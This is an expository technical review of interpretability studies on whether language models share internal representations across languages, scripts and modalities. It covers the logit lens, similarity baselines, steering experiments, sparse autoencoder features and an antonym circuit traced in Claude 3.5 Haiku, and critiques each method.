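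The best control for shared words comes from an experiment on formal semantics in another version of the paper. It paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that state who sold what to whom. A sentence and its formula share most of their words, so high similarity would be unsurprising. The researchers therefore swapped the two names in the formula for 2,233 sentences. In the example, this keeps every word but makes Evelyn the seller. The correct formula was closer to the sentence than the swapped one. But BLOOM did little better than chance, so its shared space may capture a sentence's topic better than its exact meaning. The news sentences had no comparable control, because their non-matching partners were random sentences, which usually differ in topic as well.

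Wu and colleagues also checked whether the lens shows the role of a name about to appear, such as "agent" for the seller or "recipient" for the buyer. Llama-3 almost always gave "agent" the highest probability, but after they subtracted each role's average probability, the correct role ranked highest. Llama-2 showed no such trend.

### Images and sound

Models that accept images usually cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a vector and feed the vectors into the transformer alongside the text tokens. Wu and colleagues tested two such models, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, on 1,000 photos with captions. They also tested SALMONN, a model that accepts sound, on 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking".

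In all three models, matching pairs were more similar than non-matching ones. The gain was about 0.05 or less, roughly a fifth of the gain for translations. A caption describes only part of a photo, so some difference is to be expected. Wu and colleagues stress that the models' training did not explicitly reward similarity between images and text. This is truer of Chameleon than of LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions.

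The logit lens can also be applied to single image patches. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the nearest token in its vocabulary was the correct colour word for up to just over 20% of the patches. On photos, LLaVA's patches were closer to the name of the object they showed than to the name of a random object. For Chameleon, this was true in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. In SALMONN, the words of the correct label scored higher than those of a random label, but their probability was only about 0.0002.

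These results support a common space for pictures, sound and text, but the alignment is much weaker than between languages. A difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity can be highly reliable across 1,000 pairs even if most of the hidden state is specific to the type of input.

### Steering with English words

To test whether the models use these similarities, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states with vectors derived from English words while a model was processing one data type.

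| Input | Model and layer | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | Llama-2 and Llama-3, layer 17 | added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | mostly small changes in sentiment |
| "4=1+3" and other sums | Llama-3, layer 25; Llama-2, layer 30 | added the difference between "two" and "three" | "4=1+2+1" and the like in over 90% of 846 cases |
| `range(end)` in Python | Llama-2, layer 17 | added "start" minus "end" | `range(0, end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases |
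| Image with two colours | Chameleon, from a chosen layer onwards | replaced one colour with a new one | both colours named correctly in over 80% of 48 cases |
| Animal sounds | SALMONN, layer 13 | added a new animal minus the original one | answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted as intended |

The results for arithmetic, code and images are from the best-performing strength or layer. Wu and colleagues took the vectors for code, images and sound directly from the unembedding. They used hidden states for languages and arithmetic because the unembedding vector for "good" minus the one for "bad" may resemble its Spanish counterpart even if the middle layers don't share representations across languages.

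The image experiment has the best design. If the vector for "green" only made the model more likely to write "green", it would corrupt the answer about both halves of the picture. The researchers therefore changed only the patches of one colour and counted a success only if the model also named the untouched colour correctly. The intervention worked even though the lens had found little in Chameleon's patches, which suggests that moving a hidden state along an English direction can change the model's answer even when the lens can't decode English words from that state.

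The model also cannot answer the mammal question by merely repeating the added word. The intervention had a modest effect on the answers but did not reverse them overall, as the average probability of "yes" stayed between roughly 0.57 and 0.73.

In the arithmetic experiment, the added "+1" doesn't show that the model changed its whole calculation. Once it has written "4=1+2", any model that can add would continue with "+1", whatever caused it to write the 2. Layer 30 of 32 is also too late to count as a middle layer, and by then the digit had long overtaken the English word. The experiment shows that vectors from English sentences can control digits, but it is weaker evidence about where the model solves sums.

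The sentiment results are the weakest, although Wu and colleagues call this steering consistently successful. Without steering, Llama-3's Spanish texts had a mean sentiment of 0.143. Steering with English words moved it to 0.159 in the positive direction and 0.139 in the negative direction. For Chinese texts, the score moved from 0.178 to 0.179 and 0.161, respectively. All these changes are smaller than one standard deviation across the ten random seeds. Positive steering with Chinese words also failed, lowering the score for Chinese texts to 0.153, so the method itself seems to work poorly here. The clearest success was in Llama-2, where negative English words lowered the sentiment of Spanish texts from 0.144 to 0.097, while Spanish words had almost no effect.

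### Translations in larger and newer models

Instead of comparing an English state directly with an Italian one, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared the arrangement of many sentences. For each English sentence they found the English sentence nearest to it. They then checked whether the Italian translations of the two were also close. Their measure is the information imbalance:

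$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

Here $j^*(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of sentence $i$ in language $X$, and $r^Y$ is that neighbour's rank by distance in language $Y$. A value near 0 means neighbours in one language predict neighbours in the other, and 1 means they give no information.

The tests ran 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs from novels through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each pair combined English with Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. The imbalance was lowest in the central layers for all six languages. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the imbalance rose to 1 in every layer, so the effect depends on meaning. Hungarian matched English less well than the other languages did. It is the only one of the six outside the Indo-European family, and *A theory of platonic representations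 in language models* (2026) notes that similarity rises with the closeness of two languages. But Hungarian also has the least text online, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The measure can give different results depending on which language is used to predict the other, so it also provides evidence about whether the space leans towards English. In the last quarter of the network, English sentences predicted the arrangement of their translations better than the reverse. Around the middle, where the match was best, neither language had an advantage. This suggests that the middle layers are fairly neutral and that layers nearer the output lean towards English. However, the measure would not detect whether two languages had the same arrangement in different regions of the space.

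The same method works across separate models. DeepSeek-V3's representation of photo captions predicted how the vision model DINOv2 arranged the photos, with an imbalance of about 0.10. The imbalance in the reverse direction was about 0.30. The best match was in the last layer for DINOv2, but about 40% of the way through the layers for an image model that predicts pixels one after another. The layers where meaning is concentrated therefore depend on what the model is trained to do, and "the middle layers" is a rule for models that predict the next token. This convergence between models is separate from the semantic hub finding, which concerns different inputs to one model.

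*Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (Ng, 2026), a blog post by an independent researcher, tests more recent open models. Ng wrote eight sentences on topics such as photosynthesis and cooking, each in eight languages, and compared all 2,016 pairs in Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B. In the middle layers of all four models, sentences on the same topic in different languages were more similar than sentences on different topics in the same language. This test is harder than Wu's because a shared topic has to outweigh a shared language.

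The margin was narrow. Ng reports these averages for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Pair | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 0.902 |
| Different content, same language | 0.891 |
| Different content, different language | 0.829 |

Ng describes the values as centred, meaning that each layer's average vector has been subtracted. But centring should bring the average similarity close to zero, so these values look uncentred. They also don't support Ng's statement that language identity has "almost vanished", because sharing a language raised similarity nearly as much as sharing a topic.

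Similarity curves don't show which language a space is closest to. Ng argues that the space cannot be hidden English because the Chinese-made Qwen and GLM show the same curves, but a space closer to Chinese in Qwen and to English in GPT-OSS would also produce those curves. In a smaller test with 12 formulas written in English, Python and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, content mattered only slightly more than notation, and only between about layers 27 and 33. The blog's tests on 64 sentences and 36 code and mathematics samples show that the pattern exists in current models but don't give a precise estimate of its size.

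A model's internal states for speech and text may be similar without being equally useful to it. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested two models that accept both speech and text. Spoken and written versions of the same content aligned in the middle layers, with each speech layer matching about six text layers. An exploratory test then adjusted the speech states to match the means and standard deviations of the text states. Accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when the adjustment was made at the input layer, and to 61.2% when it was made at the last layer.

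### What a similarity score depends on

Random hidden states in language models tend to be similar, although random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are normally almost at right angles. Across the 21 models that Holmström and colleagues examined, two random hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers with the most sharing, because all the hidden states point in roughly the same direction. A similarity of 0.8 or 0.9 between translations is therefore uninformative without a baseline from random pairs.

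Wu and colleagues subtracted one, but subtraction alone does not make layers comparable. If unrelated sentences have a similarity of 0.95 in one layer, translations can gain at most 0.05 there, however well they match. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, also divide by the room that is left:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

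where $s$ is the measured similarity and $\mu$ the average for unrelated questions in that layer. With $\mu = 0.90$, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.5. Without this step, some of the peak in the middle layers could reflect a lower baseline there.

Park and colleagues applied the corrected score to questions that combine English grammar with some foreign words, or foreign grammar with some English words. In the upper half of the layers, these questions lay closer to the version written entirely in the language of their grammar. The choice of words also helped determine which version they were closer to. So the position of a hidden state still depends on the form of the input as well as its meaning.

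The length of a text can distort the score as well. Many studies average the hidden states of all tokens before they compute the cosine. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that averaging cancels out what is specific to each token and leaves the direction common to all. For unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected similarity is roughly

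$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of token-specific variation to the common direction. The result grows with length even if the texts have nothing in common. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two lengths explained 23% of the variation in similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% for English and German.

Mitra and Kumar conclude that languages converge but that English's special position is an artefact of the measure. Their argument does not apply to most of the evidence that models lean towards English, which comes from the logit lens and steering. They wrongly describe Wendler and colleagues as relying on averaged cosines. Wu and colleagues used the last token, and Acevedo and colleagues averaged a fixed 20 tokens when comparing languages, so sentence length should not distort either result in this way.

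Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Mitra and Kumar recommend instead, also has problems. It compares the pattern of distances within one set of hidden states with the pattern in another. Mitra and Kumar obtained a value of 0.9997 for English and French, but only at tokens spelled the same in both languages, such as names, where high similarity is least surprising. Holmström and colleagues found that CKA hardly distinguishes multilingual models from OPT. It also failed to predict how well a model trained on a task in English performs it in other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.90 for the nearest-neighbour measure.

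Using only the last token avoids the effect of averaging, but the last hidden state is mainly used to predict the next word. After "This represents", two translations may therefore have similar hidden states because they call for similar continuations. Wu and colleagues report similar results with other templates. Acevedo and colleagues found that averages over several tokens matched better across languages than the last token did, which suggests that much of a sentence's meaning is stored at earlier positions. They also left out the final two tokens of each sentence, because closing punctuation makes any two sentences look alike.

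Holmström and colleagues' results also weaken one of the arguments against an English pivot. Shani and Basirat's method first reduces the hidden states to the directions in which they vary most. In many multilingual models, only two directions remain at the layers with the highest scores, and a classifier restricted to those two cannot tell the languages apart. The classifier identifies the language with 96 to 99% accuracy when it is applied to the directions the method discards.

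## Shared features in the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and open models

Cosine similarity measures how similar two hidden states are overall, but does not show what they have in common. Translations could score highly because they share a topic, a tone or a sentence structure. A sparse dictionary can be more specific about what they share. If one feature is active on English and Chinese descriptions of a bridge, and on little else, their hidden states share something about that bridge. However, researchers can only see concepts for which the dictionary has a feature.

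### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages and in pictures

Until 2024, researchers had trained SAEs only on fairly small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly to save computation and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They trained three dictionaries:

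| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

In the largest dictionary, about 12 million features were active on at least one of 10 million sample tokens, and the rest were counted as dead. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states.

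The best-known feature comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other bridges, monuments and sights in San Francisco. To test whether the feature depended on English, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and removed any English in parentheses. In the examples they show (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), it had the highest average activation of any feature. The Greek sentence transliterates the English name, but the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it, so a similar-sounding name cannot fully explain the result.

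The Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on photos of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the dictionary was trained only on text, so it could not have learned which pictures belong with which words. The model itself must therefore represent the photos partly in the same direction as the text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature also affects what the model writes.

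These examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are. Templeton and colleagues chose features that were easy to interpret, and state that these features do not represent the dictionary as a whole. They checked about 1,000 activations per feature to see whether the concept was present in the text. Checking whether a feature is active every time its concept appears was harder, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic test of this. A famous landmark is also a favourable case because its name refers to the same object in every language, while words such as "home" or "polite" have less exact translations.

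Some features for computer code are shared across more programming languages than others. One feature for errors was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Features for basic Python syntax were also active on similar languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues suspect that more abstract features cover more programming languages, although the error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

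### Eyes in prose, ASCII art and SVG code

Text can also contain pictures, such as ASCII art, which is drawn with characters like slashes and underscores, and SVG, a code that describes a drawing as circles, lines and curves with coordinates. An October 2025 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* examined whether the features for such drawings are the same as those for prose. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

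The researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG and removed every comment that could reveal what the drawings showed. In an SAE trained on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes in both drawings and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for eyes, mouths and noses were active on both the SVG code for a dog and the ASCII face. The post does not give the layers' numbers.

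The ASCII face used the character @ for an eye, but the @ activated the eye feature only after the preceding lines had drawn the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activated the feature only after a larger circle had drawn the outline of the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the activation disappeared. Similarly, in a dog drawn by a person, the nose activated no nose feature until the researchers moved its line of code below the lines for the eyes.

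This dependence on context rules out a simple association between a symbol and a word. Each position has access only to the code before it, not to the finished picture, so the feature reflects a guess about what a shape will turn out to be. The guess can be wrong. After the researchers moved the dog's mouth away from its eyes, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar.

For the steering test, Anthropic gave the base model of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for another in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face with a slightly lower smile. The researchers then steered it with features they had found using ordinary sentences about smiles, cats and so on. Subtracting a feature that normally makes the word "smile" more likely turned the smile into a frown, and subtracting it at about half that strength gave a straight mouth. The same feature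 also produced a frown in ASCII. Adding a "cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

Features that promote a word worked better than features that are active when the concept appears in the input. Recognising a smile and drawing one may therefore depend partly on different features, even if both kinds work across formats. The post doesn't report success rates or the number of features tested. All the inputs were text tokens, so this is an easier case than photos, which enter a model through a separate image encoder.

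### Grammatical number, gender and tense

Single examples cannot show how much of a model's knowledge is in shared features. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically for grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. Grammatical concepts are a harder test than landmarks because languages express them so differently. English usually marks a plural with "-s", for example, while other languages use other endings or change the words around the noun.

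They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which its developers designed for 23 languages. The test sentences came from a collection in those 23 languages in which linguists have labelled every word's grammar. The experiment had three steps, all at layer 16 of 32:

1. For each concept and language, train a classifier to detect the concept from the model's hidden states, for instance past tense in German.
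2. Train an SAE on the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.
3. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to each classifier's decision, and keep the 32 most influential features.

The third step uses a shortcut called attribution patching. Instead of changing every feature and running the model again, it estimates the effect from the slope of the classifier's score $m$ with respect to the feature's activation $a$:

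$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

where $a'$ is the activation in a comparison case. Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over several steps between $a$ and $a'$.

The overlap between languages reached an IoU of 50%, which means that two lists of 32 features share about 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Overlap was greatest for concepts found in many languages, such as number, and was mostly similar in Llama and Aya. Training on a balanced mixture of languages therefore does not seem necessary for shared grammatical features.

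To check that the shared features mattered, the researchers removed them and ran the classifiers again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features from Llama-3 lowered the classifiers' average performance to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the top quarter, ranked by how many languages shared them and how strongly they acted, lowered it to 64%, so this small group accounted for most of the drop.

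This result is less surprising than it sounds because the ranking partly selects for strength. Removing the top quarter should do more damage than removing an average quarter, even if the number of languages were irrelevant. The classifiers are also not part of the model, which might use other information when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on the model's output.

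They therefore also steered translations between English, French, German and Turkish by setting a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation. If the feature for plural works in every language, changing it should turn "the parent was" into "the parents were" in any output language. Changing one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. For some concepts a single feature was too weak, and some outputs were nonsensical. The strength needed also differed between concepts and languages, which would be unexpected if the features had exactly the same role in every language.

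The features were reasonably specific. Lists for different grammatical properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. The lists for singular and masculine shared 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with the same word or ending, as French does with "il".

### Features that belong to one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for the opposite, features that are active mainly in a single language. They used Llama 3.2 1B and a public set of dictionaries with about 131,000 features for each of its 16 layers, or about two million in total. For each feature, they measured on what share $p_k$ of the tokens it was active in each of 15 languages. They then scaled these shares so that they add up to one and computed the entropy:

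$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The entropy is zero for a feature that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all of them. The measure is called SAE-LAPE, after an earlier measure for neurons, language activation probability entropy. With three languages instead of 15, it could give results like these:

| Tokens on which the feature is active (French, Spanish, Chinese) | Entropy | Classification |
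|---|---|---|
| 40%, 5%, 5% | 0.64 | French |
| 40%, 30%, 10% | 0.97 | French and Spanish |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 1.10 | all three |

A separate rule determines the last column. A feature belongs to every language in which it is active at least half as often as in its top language. In the second row, Spanish reaches that level but Chinese does not. A feature must also be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of example texts in at least one language.

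With these rules, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 features that belong to one language, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were in similar layers, while those shared by nine to 15 were mostly in the early to middle layers. Suppressing the features of one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. Activating them could switch the output to that language.

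Most of the remaining two million features never entered the comparison because they are active on too few tokens, so the result doesn't show that they are shared. A feature for flowers would be active on far fewer than 10% of the tokens in any ordinary text, so SAE-LAPE would exclude it whether it was shared or not. The features that do qualify are very general. The researchers' automatic descriptions of two English ones mention conversational fragments, conjunctions, dates and punctuation. The 540 features are therefore good evidence that the model has separate features for the general form of each language, but they provide almost no information about concepts.

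These SAEs use the output of each MLP, not the residual stream, so a shared feature that the MLP in layer 5 adds can remain in the stream at layer 10 without appearing in the dictionary for layer 10. The widely shared features start early, but overlap could still be greatest in the middle layers, where earlier contributions have accumulated. The concentration of language-specific features in later layers is consistent with the need to choose words in a particular language.

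### What counts as the same text in another form

Gemma Scope 2, a public set of dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, has made it possible to measure overlap in larger open models. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used it on Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. The study uses Serbian because it has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between them without loss, so the script can change while every word stays the same.

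Karne took 300 sentences, each with a paraphrase that native speakers had checked, and compared the features active at the last token. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer. These are the averages over all layers:

| Comparison | What differs | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
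| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 |

About 22 features were active on each text at layer 31, so an IoU of 0.39 would mean about 12 or 13 shared features, compared with five for unrelated sentences. Even an English paraphrase had an IoU of only 0.63 with the original, so 0.63 is a fairer upper limit than 1. For English and Russian, the overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, though the overlap was lower in Llama.

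The small effect of script seems to contradict *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). They converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and applied SAE-LAPE to both versions. The overlap between the two versions' features was usually below 0.3, and the features for romanised text also had almost no overlap with the English ones. Removing only the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of features, but changing the word order often left most of them in place.

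The two studies count different features. Verma and colleagues included only those that SAE-LAPE associates with particular languages, which selects for features that depend on a text's form. Karne included every active feature, including those for content. The texts also differ in how natural they are. Serbian speakers use both alphabets, whereas automatically romanised text is mostly artificial, as Karne points out. Together, the results suggest that script strongly affects the features for a language's form but affects the whole set much less, at least for scripts the model has seen in ordinary use.

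Karne also followed individual features. The test began with features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic label described content, such as "political leaders". It then measured how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer of 62 | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
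|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the features were inactive 77 to 96% of the time, so they carried over to Serbian far better than chance. But they were less reliable in Serbian, and the difference grew with depth. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic.

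The comparison with English and Russian is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne selected features that already worked in those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Cyrillic is probably the rarer form of Serbian online, which suggests that a shared feature works best on the forms most common in the model's training data.

The failures may be less serious than they appear from the labels. When Karne inspected 60 cases by hand, only 58% of the missed sentences at least partly expressed the labeled concept. In the others, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some other reason, so "political leaders" may be an incomplete description of what the two languages have in common.

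### Features that recur and features that matter

A feature can be active in many languages without having the same function in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this for translation in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*. An earlier study of Gemma 2 had identified features that start a translation, but it used only English instructions and translations from English. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. One setting, translation from Chinese into Japanese with a Chinese instruction, contained no English.

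The researchers required features to be active in most of the examples and to push the hidden state in a consistent direction. Twenty-two features in Gemma 2 2B and another 22 in Gemma 3 4B met these conditions in all four settings. They then switched off or doubled each feature at the last token of the prompt and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

Only one feature in each model behaved as expected, improving translations when doubled and worsening them when removed. In Gemma 2, this feature was in layer 10 of 26. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The Gemma 3 feature was in layer 20 of 34. In a wider test with 23 combinations of six languages, doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translations in every combination. Doubling the Gemma 3 feature improved them in all but one,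 which had Arabic as both the source language and the language of the instruction, although some of its gains were too small to be statistically reliable.

The other 21 features in each model mostly had small or inconsistent effects, though a few had large effects of a different kind. For example, removing one feature in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score, so the model probably depends on its normal level for something more general. A small effect doesn't prove that a feature is unused, since other features may compensate when only one changes.

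The one-in-22 ratio applies to features for starting a translation and may be very different for concepts such as "bridge". Still, it means that an IoU of 0.39 or 0.50 does not measure the share of the model's computation that languages have in common.

### How a dictionary can split one concept by language

The features in a dictionary depend on its size as well as on the model. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco. It split into two features in the medium-sized one and 11 more specific features in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and a concept could split by language in the same way, with separate features for "flower" in English, French and other languages.

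The training objective of an SAE can favour such a split even if the model's own representation is perfectly shared. Suppose that the hidden state for "fleur" is the sum of a flower direction and a French direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A dictionary could represent it in two ways:

$$h = 1 \cdot d_{\text{flower}} + 1 \cdot d_{\text{French}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h = \sqrt{2} \cdot d_{\text{French flower}}$$

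Both have zero reconstruction error, but the basic objective also penalises the sum of the activations, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second, so it favours the specialised feature. Dictionary size limits the number of such features. Representing 1,000 concepts in ten languages takes 1,010 features if concepts and languages have separate features, but 10,000 if each feature combines a concept with a language. A small dictionary will therefore tend to have shared concept features, while a large one has more room to split them by language.

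Whether a concept gets its own feature also depends on how often it appears. For animals, foods, cities and chemical elements, Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. If the same rule applied to languages, a landmark mentioned once in a million tokens would probably have a feature. But if only 1% of those mentions were in Greek, the Greek name would appear once in 100 million tokens, probably too rarely to get a separate feature. Rare languages would then share features with common ones partly because the dictionary had too little text to learn separate ones.

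Training a dictionary on mostly English text has a similar effect. The dictionary may lack features for what is specific to Greek, in which case that information ends up in the reconstruction error and the IoU is too high because it counts only the features that exist. The features that do appear as shared are not created by the English training text, since a Greek sentence activates a feature learned from English only if its hidden state points in that feature's direction. This problem could affect the dictionaries of Brinkmann and colleagues and the ones for Gemma 2.

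*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) provides some evidence for this bias. It compares dictionaries trained on multilingual text with Llama Scope, a public set for Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, languages were harder to tell apart in Llama Scope's features than in the model's residual stream. The paper attributes this to both the mostly English training text and the design of the SAEs, but it does not separate the two causes.

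The evidence for splitting by language is weaker. Karne repeated the overlap measurements with dictionaries of 262,000 features, 16 times the original size, and overlap fell by a similar amount in every comparison. If the larger dictionaries had mainly split concepts by language, overlap between English and Russian should have fallen more than overlap between an English sentence and its paraphrase. Splitting therefore does not seem to affect languages in particular in dictionaries up to this size. It remains unknown whether it does in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had far more features.

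Other public dictionaries allow comparisons, but the causes of any differences are not always easy to separate. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features. One model has dictionaries of two sizes, but the larger one also allows 100 active features per token instead of 50, so either change could explain a difference in overlap. The selection rules also differ between model families. Qian and Scherrer explain that Gemma Scope 2 keeps every feature above a learned threshold, whereas the Qwen dictionaries keep a fixed number of the strongest features. With a fixed number, a concept feature can be excluded because features for the language are stronger.

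Splitting could also explain some of the failures in Serbian. When the "Olympic athletes" feature is inactive on the Cyrillic sentence, the model may have lost part of the meaning, or a more general or more specific feature may be active instead. Karne did not examine which other features were active.

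## The "opposite of small" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the effect of model size

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt about the opposite of "small" to its answer in English, French and Chinese. A list of active features doesn't show this path. They studied the model, a lightweight commercial one that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. In each language the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer.

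A complete attribution graph is too complicated to read, even for a prompt of a few words, so the researchers removed the features and links that contributed little to the answer and grouped the remaining features by hand. The graph also has nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and these nodes have no interpretation. Anthropic says that understanding one graph takes a few hours of human work, and Lindsey and colleagues found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The antonym circuit, one of the successes, shows that such a circuit exists but not how common such circuits are.

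### From "petit" to "grand"

In the French prompt, "contraire" spans several tokens. The model first combines them, which activates abstract features for opposites that are also active in other languages. At the position of "petit", early features represent the word's meaning as a size. At the final quotation mark, antonym features become active in the middle layers, followed by features that promote words for "large".

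The model tracks the language in parallel. In the first few layers, features at the quotation mark respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in French or the beginning of a French document. Together with the features for "large", they activate features that promote the French word "grand". The English and Chinese graphs have the same structure, with their own language features. Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and a language.

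The graphs are missing one of the most important links, from the antonym features to the features for "large". The antonym features seem to bring about "large" mainly by changing attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. The researchers added this link to their diagrams as a dotted line and call it a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness of their analysis. Their evidence for the link comes from changing the antonym features and observing the effect on the features for "large".

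The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. Ten features were therefore active in every language but had too little influence in at least one to stay in its graph. The pruning cut-off may explain some of this, since a feature's influence can be just above it in French and just below it in Chinese. The model may also reach the answer by partly different routes for the three prompts.

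The researchers had labelled these groups multilingual partly because the features are active on text in many languages, so a high proportion is expected, and 20 out of 27 is not an estimate for the whole model. The count is more useful as a check on the labels, and it shows that seven of the 27 features were inactive on at least one of the three prompts.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

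If the three parts are separate, it should be possible to replace one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tried this for each part by suppressing its features and activating others in their place.

| Part replaced | Where in the model | Source of the new features | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, by synonym | last token, middle layers | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
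| Small, by hot | the token for "small", early layers | English prompt asking for the opposite of "hot" | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Prompt's language, by another | last token, first few layers | features that detect the new language | an antonym of "small" in the new language |

In the first two swaps, features found on an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese runs, and the model still answered in French or Chinese. This is direct evidence for claim (b), that a representation from one language works inside another. It also shows that these features don't strongly push the model to answer in English. In the third swap, the language changed while the question stayed the same, which shows that the model handles the two separately even though it needs both to choose a word.

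The synonym swap required activations well outside the normal range. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the swap began to work at about four times. The experiment therefore shows that the features can redirect the answer, but not that they are enough to do so at their usual strength. The transcoder may capture only part of the model's signal for synonyms, in which case stronger activation has to make up for the rest. The synonym and antonym features also all respond to somewhat similar directions, and the directions they write are at most slightly opposed, so turning the antonym features down does little to turn the synonym features up.

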